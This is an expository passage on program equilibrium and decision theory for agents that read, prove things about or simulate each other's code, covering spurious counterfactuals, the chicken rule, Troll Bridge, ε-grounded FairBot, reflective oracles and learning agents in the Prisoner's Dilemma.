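
Both players use DUPOC with probability at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appears in all of them. In the simplest mixture, a player submits DUPOC with probability $d$ and CooperateBot otherwise. An opponent that submits DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DUPOC, for an average of $3(1-d)$. If $d$ is at least one third, this is no better than the 2 it would get by cooperating. CooperateBot can therefore be part of an equilibrium, but only alongside enough programs that defect against defectors.

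In the partially cooperative equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both players cooperate when two CooperateBots meet, when CooperateBot meets OBot, or when two EBots meet, which happens with total probability 11/18. In the fully defecting equilibria, each player submits either DefectBot alone or a mixture of two thirds DefectBot and one third OBot.

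Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than the average become more common, to see which equilibria a population might reach. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every run ended in full cooperation. In 955 runs, CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC all survived. Once only these three programs are left, they all earn 2 in every meeting, so selection no longer favours any of them. DUPOC was present at the end of every run, making up between 15% and 100% of the population.

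These simulations assumed that proofs of failure do not fit within the limit, which affects DUPOC's meetings with DBot and EBot. Under the opposite assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. The results also depend on which programs are included. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the original simulations after adding CupodTrollBot and a similar program, DupocTrollBot, which cooperates with everything except DUPOC. In these simulations, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. DupocTrollBot gives DefectBot an advantage, because DefectBot gets 3 against it while DUPOC gets 0. If DUPOC becomes rare in a population made up almost entirely of DefectBot and OBot, it earns more than 0 only when it meets another DUPOC, so it spreads extremely slowly.

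## Misleading proofs about one's own action

FairBot and DUPOC look for proofs about what their counterpart does. An agent using proof-based decision theory looks for proofs about what follows from its own actions. It reads "if I did $a$, I would get $u$" as the sentence "I do $a$ → I get $u$" in the language of PA, accepts the sentence if PA proves it, and takes the action with the best proved payoff. If this worked, it would supply the logical counterfactuals that Dai's theory and functional decision theory need, without a graph or a ranking of impossible worlds.

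Let $A$ be the action that the agent's procedure returns and $U$ the payoff it receives. The agent has the code of its own procedure and of the whole situation, including the counterpart. Soares and Fallenstein write the rule like this:

1. List the possible payoffs from best to worst.
2. Start with the best payoff, $u$. For each action $a$ in turn, check whether PA proves $A=a\to U=u$, and return $a$ if it does.
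3. If no action passes, repeat with the next payoff on the list.
4. If the list runs out, return the first action in alphabetical order.

Against an exact copy of itself, the agent first looks for a proof that some action gives it 3. There should be none, because the copy makes the same choice, so cooperating gives 2 and defecting gives 0. The agent then looks for a proof that some action gives it 2. It finds a proof that cooperating does, using only the code of the situation, and both players cooperate.

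The agent did not have to locate its copy first, a requirement that was one of the obstacles to Soares and Fallenstein's graphs. The search gives the same result when the counterpart's code is in another programming language, provided PA can prove that the code returns the same action as the agent.

This argument has a gap, because $A=a\to U=u$ is false only when the agent does $a$ and does not get $u$. If PA could prove that the agent does not cooperate, it could therefore also prove that cooperating gives 3, or a million. Here the search order closes the gap. If PA proved that the agent does not cooperate, it would also prove that cooperating gives 3. The agent checks for that proof first, so it would cooperate, and PA would have proved something false. The same reasoning rules out a proof that the agent does not defect. With other search orders, the gap can remain.

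### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an agent the easiest choice they can think of. It can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It spends a long but limited time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

$$(A=5\to U=x)\wedge(A=10\to U=y)$$

in which $x$ is greater than $y$. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail, since the agent simply gets whichever bill it takes.

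The search succeeds if it runs long enough. Let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof within the agent's reach. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. The second half of $P$ therefore has a false "if" part, which makes it true.
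4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. PA can follow this reasoning from the two programs' code, so it proves $\Box P\to P$.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$.
6. The agent finds a proof of $P$ and takes the $5.

PA proves "If the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing." This is true as a material conditional, but only because the agent takes the $5, and the agent takes the $5 because it has proved this sentence. Such a conditional is called a spurious counterfactual. A longer proof search doesn't help, because it is what lets the agent find the proof.

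Demski and Garrabrant compare this with a person who knows she will take the $10. If asked what would have to be true for her to take the $5, she may say she would have to be blind. This strange prediction does no harm, because taking the $5 still looks worse. The agent in the example makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it never finds out that the option is better.

This agent's design is lopsided, because it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer design would look for the payoff of each action and choose the larger. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014), on updateless decision theory, showed that this can also fail if the agent knows enough about the order of its own search. Suppose the agent knows that if there is a proof that the $10 gives $0, it will find that proof before any proof that the $10 gives something else. If PA proves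 that the agent takes the $5, then it also proves that the agent does not take the $10, and hence that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0. The agent finds that proof first, compares $0 with $5, and takes the $5. PA can therefore prove that if it proves the agent takes the $5, the agent does take it. By Löb's theorem again, PA then proves that the agent takes the $5. This argument depends on knowing the search order, because otherwise PA could not infer from the existence of a proof that the agent will find it first.

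Slepnev, who credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, described a version in which the agent does not search for proofs itself. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), another program gives the agent a proof that some action is best, and the agent takes that action if the proof is valid. One action is worth 5 and the other 10, and the program looks for a proof that the action worth 5 is best. If it finds one, the agent takes that action, which makes the conclusion true. Such a proof exists by Löb's theorem. Checking the proof for errors does not protect the agent, because the proof is valid.

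### Conditional cooperation and conditional defection

Critch and colleagues designed two programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma that test a conditional about their own action. One of them, CIMCIC, is short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation" from the counterpart. It searches for a proof of "I cooperate → my counterpart cooperates" that is at most $k$ characters long, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. This is a weaker requirement than that of DUPOC, which needs an unconditional proof that its counterpart cooperates.

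When CIMCIC plays an exact copy of itself, "I cooperate" and "my copy cooperates" are the same sentence about the same program and input. Any sentence implies itself, so the proof takes a line or two and both cooperate. Critch and colleagues use their bounded version of Löb's theorem for this case. The theorem also covers CIMCIC against DUPOC, where the two sentences differ, and shows that both agents cooperate once $k$ is large enough.

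CooperateBot cooperates whatever CIMCIC does. The proof system can prove this, so it can also prove that if CIMCIC cooperates, CooperateBot cooperates. CIMCIC therefore cooperates and gets 1 less than it would have by defecting.

Against DefectBot, the conditional "I cooperate → DefectBot cooperates" is equivalent to "I defect", since DefectBot never cooperates. If CIMCIC found a proof of the conditional, it would cooperate, and the proof system would have proved a false statement. There is no such proof, so CIMCIC defects. The conditional is then true, but CIMCIC could not have proved it within its proof search limit.

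DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") cooperates unless it finds a proof of "I cooperate → my counterpart defects". Critch and colleagues proved that it defects against its own copy and against CUPOD, even though the rule looks like a sensible precaution against exploiters. In an exercise, they state that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other.

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved that this answer is wrong and that DIMCID defects against every program, given a large enough limit. Let $p$ be "DIMCID defects against this counterpart" and $q$ be "this counterpart defects against DIMCID". The sentence that DIMCID tries to prove is $\neg p\to q$, which is equivalent to $p\vee q$, "$p$ or $q$". DIMCID defects exactly when it finds a proof, so

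$$p\leftrightarrow\Box_k(p\vee q)$$

The rest takes three steps:

1. Anyone with a proof of $p$ can turn it into a proof of "$p$ or $q$". So if $p$ is provable, $p\vee q$ is provable.
2. By the equivalence above, if $p\vee q$ is provable, then $p$ is true. So if $p$ is provable, it is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, $p$ is provable, so DIMCID defects.

The argument does not depend on $q$. DIMCID proves "if I cooperate, CooperateBot defects" even though CooperateBot cannot defect. The sentence is true because DIMCID does not cooperate. The table gives each program's own payoff.

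| | Exact copy | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIMCIC | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DIMCID | 0 | 3 | 0 |

CIMCIC and DIMCID both rely on a material conditional, which is true whenever its "if" part is false. CIMCIC cooperates when it finds its proof, which makes the "if" part true, so the counterpart must also cooperate and CIMCIC never gets −1. DIMCID defects when it finds its proof, which makes the "if" part false, so the conditional holds whatever the counterpart does. The agent that takes the $5 has the same problem as DIMCID, because acting on its proof makes the "if" part false.

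The result also settled what happens when DUPOC plays DIMCID, which Critch and colleagues had left open. DIMCID defects, so DUPOC can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, and DUPOC defects too. When Duclaux and colleagues added CIMCIC and its mirror image to the ten programs that included DupocTrollBot, all the simulated populations reached full cooperation, and CIMCIC survived alongside DUPOC in every one. DupocTrollBot does not defect against CIMCIC.

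### Repairs and their costs

The best-known repair is to make the agent do whatever it can prove it won't do. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, credits the idea partly to Vladimir Nesov, who had worked out the rule earlier that year. The agent first checks whether its proof system proves $A\neq a$ for some action $a$, and if so, it takes that action. Otherwise, it finds a provable payoff for each action and takes the action with the highest payoff. Decision theorists call the first step "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

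In the choice between bills, PA can prove from the code of the situation that taking the $10 gives $10. If it also proved that taking the $10 gives nothing, it could prove that the agent does not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, it can therefore prove only the correct payoff for taking the $10. The same argument gives a payoff of 2 for cooperating with an exact copy and 0 for defecting, so the agent cooperates.

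Under the chicken rule, the agent's own proof system can never prove what the agent will do. Benson-Tilsen calls this deliberate sabotage of the agent's self-knowledge, and says it is unclear whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule can also prevent cooperation with a counterpart that is not a copy of the agent. FairBot, for example, cooperates only if PA proves that the agent cooperates. But a proof that the agent cooperates is also a proof that it does not defect, which would trigger the chicken rule. So if the agent uses PA too, FairBot finds no proof and defects. A counterpart needs a stronger proof system to predict this agent.

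Slepnev's agent also can't evaluate an action when it can't prove a payoff for it. A commenter on his post calls the Prisoner's Dilemma trivial for this method when payoffs and programs are identical, moderately difficult when the programs differ, and not yet solvable when the payoffs differ.

The halting oracle in Slepnev's title is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program ever stops. Since a program can search for a proof and stop when it finds one, the oracle can also determine whether a proof exists. Slepnev wanted the oracle because a search with a length limit depends on a number that the decision problem doesn't determine, and a search without a limit might stop at a misleading proof. With the oracle, he could define the best action as the one that the proof system proves to be best, if there is one. No computer can contain such an oracle, but Soares and Fallenstein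 accept this because they want a definition of a good decision rather than a program to run.

The oracle alone doesn't prevent spurious counterfactuals. Benson-Tilsen's agent has an oracle and can still take the $5. The oracle even supports the bad argument, because with it a proof exists exactly when the agent will find it.

Another approach is to order the search so that the agent finds the genuine proofs first. Looking at short proofs first works in the simple case, since it takes only a few lines to show that each bill is worth its face value. But suppose the program that pays out the $10 runs a long, pointless calculation before paying. A genuine proof has to work through the calculation, while the spurious one only needs to show that the agent never reaches it, so an agent that tries short proofs first will take the $5. Slepnev adds that if the long calculation ended in a payout of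 0, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

Another suggestion, from a comment under Slepnev's 2011 post, was to reject a conditional if refuting its "if" part or proving its "then" part is easier than proving the conditional directly. The reply was that someone could rig the proof system to make chosen proofs longer, so any guarantee of good behaviour would depend on how the system lists its proofs.

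Benson-Tilsen asked in what order an agent with an oracle can safely check the possible payoffs of each action when the payoff depends only on the action. For each action, the agent records the first payoff that PA proves. Its final choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the payoff it checks first for that action. It takes the $5 if it first checks whether the $5 gives 5 and whether the $10 gives 0, but it takes the $10 if it first checks whether each bill gives 10. Benson-Tilsen proved that checking the best conceivable payoff first for every action is the only way to guarantee the best choice in all such situations. This amounts to another form of the chicken rule, since any action that the agent provably won't take now looks as good as possible.

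Soares and Fallenstein's rule also starts from the best payoff, which is why it gave the right answer for the exact copy. They point out that it works only when an agent applies it to its own choice. Suppose that actions called High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and that somebody uses the rule to work out what a program that always returns Low should have done. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the rule checks Med before High, it recommends Med. The program's behaviour doesn't depend on the search, so no contradiction rules out the bad proof. An agent therefore can't rely on this rule to work out what would happen if its counterpart acted differently.

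Demski and Garrabrant also consider epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at random to learn from experience what it leads to. After taking the $10 a few times, for example, the agent will know what it is worth. The method works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore.

An agent that explores at random learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a rule. In their example, the agent applies for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. A random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it. An agent that concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile, and stole regularly, would not get the job. Similarly, if a counterpart cooperates with agents it expects to cooperate, an agent that defects once at random will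 get a payoff of 3, but one that has learned from this to defect will get 0. Exact copies have the same problem unless their random choices coincide. If only one of them explores, it defects against a cooperator and learns that defecting is worth 3.

### The troll bridge

Demski (2019) illustrates a problem with the chicken rule in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and staying off the bridge 0. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so an agent that crossed would get 10.

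The agent looks for the highest payoff that PA can prove for each action, takes the better action, and stays off the bridge in case of a tie. This design avoids the mistake with the $5 and the $10. The following argument takes place inside PA:

1. Suppose the agent crosses, and suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. PA easily proves that staying off gives 0. From the agent's code, it crosses only if PA also proves that crossing gives something better than that.
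3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But the agent does cross, and PA can verify this by checking the proof that led it to. So PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if PA proves that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing gives −10.

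The agent finds this proof and stays where it is.

The same thing can happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the counterpart makes the same move as the agent, except that it always defects if PA is inconsistent. Cooperating then actually gives the agent 2, and defecting gives it 0. The same argument, with "cooperate" in place of "cross" and −1 in place of −10, shows that PA proves cooperating gives −1. An agent of this kind therefore defects, and both players get 0, although the counterpart would have cooperated if the agent had.

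One response is that the agent is right to refuse. It acts only on proofs, and by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove that PA is consistent, so it has no proof that the bridge is safe. Demski accepts the refusal itself in this version. A commenter under his post defends the reasoning too, arguing that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. The commenter also denies that the agent imagines it can control whether its logic is sound. In the commenter's analogy, if someone would jump off a roof only after falsely proving it wise, jumping would show that something had gone wrong, but it would not make them insane.

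Demski draws the other lesson, that what would happen if an agent acted differently can't simply be whatever PA proves to follow from the action. He argues that the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain of disaster. He compares the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a mad player would make it, but who believes this only because she has already rejected the move. She has to work out where the move leads before she can call it mad.

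His case is stronger when the agent can weigh risks. Suppose the agent assigns probability zero to anything PA refutes, crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing (a version of the chicken rule), and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the probability-zero clause. An almost identical argument makes the agent certain that crossing would lead to an explosion. It refuses to cross even if the explosion would reduce its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing would add 10. A reasonable agent might doubt its own logic a little, but it would not give up a gain of 10 to avoid a small chance of losing a millionth. The commenter's defence doesn't seem to cover this case.

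Experience doesn't solve the problem either if the troll also counts random exploration as a bad reason to cross. Demski describes an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate its payoffs over many rounds. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then discover the proof and never cross again. An agent that learned only by trial and error could keep crossing if it started optimistic enough, because it would never look for the proof.

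Demski thinks Troll Bridge is what the Smoking Lesion problem should have been. The lesion's counterpart is an inconsistency in the agent's logic, which would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge. The proof-based agent treats crossing as evidence of the inconsistency, much as an evidential agent treats smoking as evidence of the lesion. This suggests that proof search does not avoid the dispute between evidential and causal theorists, because an agent that considers what its action implies is already reasoning as evidential theorists recommend.

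Accepting Demski's lesson still requires a replacement for provable implication. Removing the chicken rule would make the agent vulnerable to the $5 proof again, and proofs of that kind are much more common than trolls. Judging counterfactuals by the length of their proofs does not help, because Eisenstat's example was originally a counterexample to that idea. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the other always pays 5. Demski leaves open the possibility that the problem is too hard, and that any agent that reasons logically about itself will be vulnerable to some argument of this kind.

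## Modelling an agent that is modelling you

A program that has its counterpart's code can run it instead of proving things about it. The simplest cooperative program of this kind runs its counterpart against itself and copies the resulting move. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot. It would also work if the players submitted programs in turn, since a second player who knew that the first program would copy its move would do best to submit a cooperator. But when two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other, the simulated programs start simulations of their own, and no program ever returns a move.

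Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, broke the loop with a program called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates its counterpart's program playing against ε-grounded FairBot and copies the counterpart's move.

### Why the simulations stop

When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, every program in the chain of simulations has a chance ε of stopping it. The chain contains exactly $n$ simulations with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so its expected depth is

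$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^n=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

This is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01. The chain ends with probability 1. The last program ends it by cooperating, the program simulating that one copies the move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate with probability 1, however small ε is.

To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose one player submits ε-grounded FairBot and the other submits a program that cooperates with it with probability $p$. That program receives the same input whether it is making the real move or running inside a simulation, so $p$ is the same in both cases. ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)p$. A counterpart's cooperation is worth 3 and a player's own cooperation costs 1, so the other player expects

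$$3\big[\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)p\big]-p=3\varepsilon+(2-3\varepsilon)p$$

If ε is below two thirds, the expected payoff is largest when $p$ is 1, where it equals 2. A program that always defects gets only 3ε, or 0.03 if ε is 0.01.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Tit for tat loses a little in the first round against a player that always defects. Similarly, ε-grounded FairBot has an expected payoff of −ε against DefectBot, whereas a FairBot that relies on proofs never cooperates with a defector. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) called the repeated simulation wasteful, since the proof-based programs only have to find one proof. Oesterheld replied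 that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and compute the result without running every simulation.

Simulation also has a practical advantage. It may be hopeless to prove anything about a large neural network, but one can still run it.

ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. To avoid this, it would need to know whether its counterpart would still cooperate if it defected. Running the counterpart against DefectBot doesn't answer that question, because DefectBot is a different program. Oesterheld told Filan that this counterfactual runs into the usual trouble of conditioning on something that may be false. It becomes easier to define if programs can run each other but not read each other's code. One can then replace every call that the counterpart makes to the agent's program with "defect" and see what the counterpart does.

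Oesterheld also gave a reason to be careful about exploiting CooperateBot. A player could choose at random from a series of programs that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that exploits CooperateBot would then face defection from the second program in the series.

### Proofs meet simulations

Two players who both want to cooperate might choose different methods, one searching for proofs and the other running simulations. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that the two kinds of program usually cooperate with each other. Let $F$ be "FairBot cooperates" and $G$ be "ε-grounded FairBot cooperates" when these two programs meet. PA proves each of these lines:

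1. $\Box G\to F$. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its counterpart does.
2. $F\to G$. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if FairBot cooperates, it does too.
3. $\Box G\to G$. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. $G$. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

FairBot therefore finds its proof, and both programs cooperate. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem, because it searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my counterpart cooperates", which is line 2 with CIMCIC in place of FairBot.

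PrudentBot is the exception because it requires a proof that its counterpart defects against DefectBot, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3ε, while ε-grounded FairBot gets −ε. Oesterheld fixes this by having PrudentBot accept a proof that its counterpart defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, where θ is at most 1 − ε. With that change, and if ε is at most two thirds, any two of the four programs cooperate and form a program equilibrium, though CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

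This partly answers the worry that programmers would have to agree on a method in advance. They still have to agree on what counts as cooperation, which is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in games with several ways to share the gains.

### Several counterparts

With two counterparts, a program that simulates both starts $2(1-\varepsilon)$ new simulations on average, and each of those does the same. If ε is below one half, this average is above 1, so the simulations can multiply faster than they stop. Simulating one counterpart at random avoids the problem, but if that counterpart defects, the program cannot tell whether the counterpart defected first or was punishing the third player.

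Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, made the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first number below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. If there are three, for example, it runs all the programs, including its own, on the list with the first number removed, then the first two, then all three. It treats the results as a record of three rounds of play and responds as a player would in the fourth.

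All the simulations stop at the same number in the list, so the tree has a limited depth. Many of the simulations are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse results, the expected running time is finite and grows only as a power of 1/ε. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1.

These programs can support almost everything that matching texts can. Cooper and colleagues prove that they have an equilibrium for any payoffs the players could reach together, provided each player gets strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. But the programs must agree on the list and on ε, and must punish anyone who chooses using private random numbers.

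Without a shared list, some of these equilibria disappear. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector.

Suppose pirate 1 switches to a program that privately decides at random whether to defect, with probability 3/4. The other two simulate this program with their own random numbers. Each sees a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. If each hires a lawyer on seeing a defection, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 if it defects and 10 if it cooperates, which averages 13. Its expected payoff is

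$$\tfrac{9}{16}(9)+\tfrac{7}{16}(13)=10.75$$

This is more than the 10 it gets by cooperating. If the others respond by defecting instead, it still gets about 10.66. Full cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium for these programs, because the other two cannot coordinate their punishment.

Cooper and colleagues show that without shared randomness, no kind of simulation-based program can support every equilibrium that programs can support by matching texts. Which equilibria simulation-based programs can still support is an open question. They also prove that private randomness is enough for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two moves. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is such a game, so it is not affected.

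### When prediction goes in a circle

An agent may have to predict its counterpart from past behaviour, without seeing its code. A Bayesian agent does this by assigning prior weights to a list of hypotheses and updating them on evidence. If the true hypothesis has positive prior weight, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that Bayesian agents who meet this condition in a repeated game end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium.

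The condition is hard to meet when the counterpart is another agent of the same kind. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why with two agents, each of which has a list of policies that the other might follow:

1. Agent 1 works out its best policy given its list. That policy may be missing from agent 2's list.
2. Adding it to agent 2's list changes agent 2's predictions, and so may change agent 2's best policy.
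3. Agent 2's new policy may be missing from agent 1's list. Adding it there may change agent 1's best policy again.

The agents need lists of possible environments that include the best responses to those same lists. Even a list of every computable environment isn't enough. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, plans perfectly using roughly such a list, with more weight on simpler environments. But no program can do what AIXI does, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not on the first one's list.

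A halting oracle does not help, because it cannot answer questions about programs that consult it. A stronger oracle could answer those questions, but not questions about programs that consult the stronger oracle. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 the existence of reflective oracles, which avoid this hierarchy. A reflective oracle can be asked whether a program that may consult the same oracle outputs 1 with probability greater than $q$. If the probability is exactly $q$, the oracle may answer at random.

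The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

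With a reflective oracle, two programs that copy each other's probability of cooperating would no longer run forever. But any shared probability would be consistent, including zero, so as Filan notes, the outcome would depend on the oracle. Adding ε removes this freedom. If the two programs cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then

$$p=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)p$$

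The only solution is $p=q=1$.

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Jan Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate one with guesses that eventually settle. Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, are ordinary programs. They treat the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a bet on it, and set prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The statements can be about what programs will do, including programs that use the inductor. Two agents could therefore form increasingly good estimates of each other's choices without simulating each other in full. However, the guarantees apply only in the long run, and early estimates can be badly wrong.

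Reflective oracles and logical inductors both let agents predict others as complex as themselves. Neither determines what an agent should expect to follow from an action it never takes.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, let the agent's hypotheses cover its own behaviour as well. They call such a hypothesis a universe. It gives probabilities both for what the agent will do and for what it will observe next, including the effects of other agents' choices. The agent then treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in:

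$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of universe $\lambda$, $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the agent's action, and $\rho$ is the weighted average of all the universes' predictions. A universe gains weight if it gave the action a higher probability than the average did. A conventional Bayesian agent, by contrast, updates its beliefs about its environment only on what it observes.

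The worked case is the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, in which an agent has conclusive proof that its counterpart is an exact copy. This leaves only universes in which both make the same choice. By cooperating, the agent rules out the universes where both defect and keeps those where both cooperate, which are better for it, so it cooperates.

This is the evidential theorist's calculation for an exact copy, and Meulemans and colleagues say that their agents follow evidential decision theory. They set aside functional decision theory because they consider it hard to formalise for agents that make a sequence of choices. They also describe where beliefs about similarity could come from. A universe containing two similar agents has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated agents, because the description can use the same program twice. An agent that gives more weight to simpler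 universes therefore starts out expecting some connection between its own policy and its environment.

Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as a situation in which each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs about the universe. These include its beliefs about itself and about how its behaviour correlates with that of others. In symbols, for every agent $i$,

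$$\pi_i\in\arg\max_{\pi}\ V(\rho_i^{\pi})$$

where $\rho_i^{\pi}$ combines the policy $\pi$ with what agent $i$ expects to observe after each action, and $V$ is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. They prove that their agents converge to approximately such an equilibrium if they have a grain of truth. To show that agents can meet this condition, they extend reflective oracles to agents that predict themselves, and they also construct an alternative to those oracles.

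### An expectation that nothing checks

The convergence theorem behind this result covers the histories that actually occur, but not what would have followed an action that the agent never takes.

If two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, the threat of later punishment doesn't affect their choices. As before, cooperating is better for an agent when $q_C+q_D$ exceeds 4/3, where $q_C$ and $q_D$ are the probabilities that the two agents' moves match if it cooperates and if it defects.

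Suppose both agents always cooperate. Experience pushes $q_C$ towards 1 but doesn't directly test $q_D$, so they continue to cooperate as long as $q_D$ stays above one third. If both always defect, experience pushes $q_D$ towards 1, and they continue to defect as long as $q_C$ stays below one third. Both patterns can be subjective embedded equilibria of the same game. In the cooperative one, each agent cooperates because it expects the other to defect if it defects, and neither ever finds out whether this is true. If one of them is actually facing CooperateBot, it gets 2 forever when it could have had 3 by defecting.

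Meulemans and colleagues do require these expectations to be defined. Under a condition they call a "grain of uncertainty", their agents must give some probability to every action after every history. Including a universe in which everything happens at random satisfies this condition. But suppose that after a long run of cooperation, that universe is the only one left that allows the agent to defect. The agent then expects that if it defects, its counterpart will cooperate half the time. This makes defecting worth 1.5, so the agent keeps cooperating. If the leftover universe instead contained a counterpart that always cooperates, defecting would be worth 3, and the agent would defect. Even between exact twins, the choice could depend on a hypothesis included only to keep the probabilities defined. Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which associated its best action with damage from cosmic rays,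 had much the same problem.

Occasionally defecting as an experiment would not necessarily help. As with random exploration, a twin that defects alone learns only what happens when it acts differently from its copy, while the argument for cooperating was based on what happens when both act the same way.

An agent that has proof its counterpart is a copy seems to have good grounds for setting $q_D$ to 1, but those grounds come from knowing the counterpart's program, and the learning theorem adds little. For an agent without such proof, the preference for simple universes gives some reason to expect similarity but doesn't guarantee that $q_D$ is above one third. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which beliefs must reflect the true similarities between agents, but their agents converge to it only under additional conditions.

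### Learning to recognise a counterpart

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, members of the same team, tested a practical version of these ideas in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). They trained small neural networks to play 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each network based its moves on the history of the current game. It played half its games against another learning network and half against simple strategies, each defined by five randomly chosen probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each possible result of the previous round. Nobody told the network which kind of opponent it faced.

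Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning that builds no model of the opponent. The other trained a network to predict actions, observations and rewards together, then favoured the actions that led to high rewards in its own predictions. Averaged over 10 runs, networks trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other. When the researchers told the networks whom they were playing, or removed the simple strategies from training, the networks ended up defecting.

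A further series of experiments with the predictive method suggests why:

1. A network trained only against the simple strategies learned to identify its opponent during a game and adapt to it.
2. Weis and colleagues froze that network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort it, playing so that the frozen network's best reply was to cooperate while getting the smaller share of the reward.
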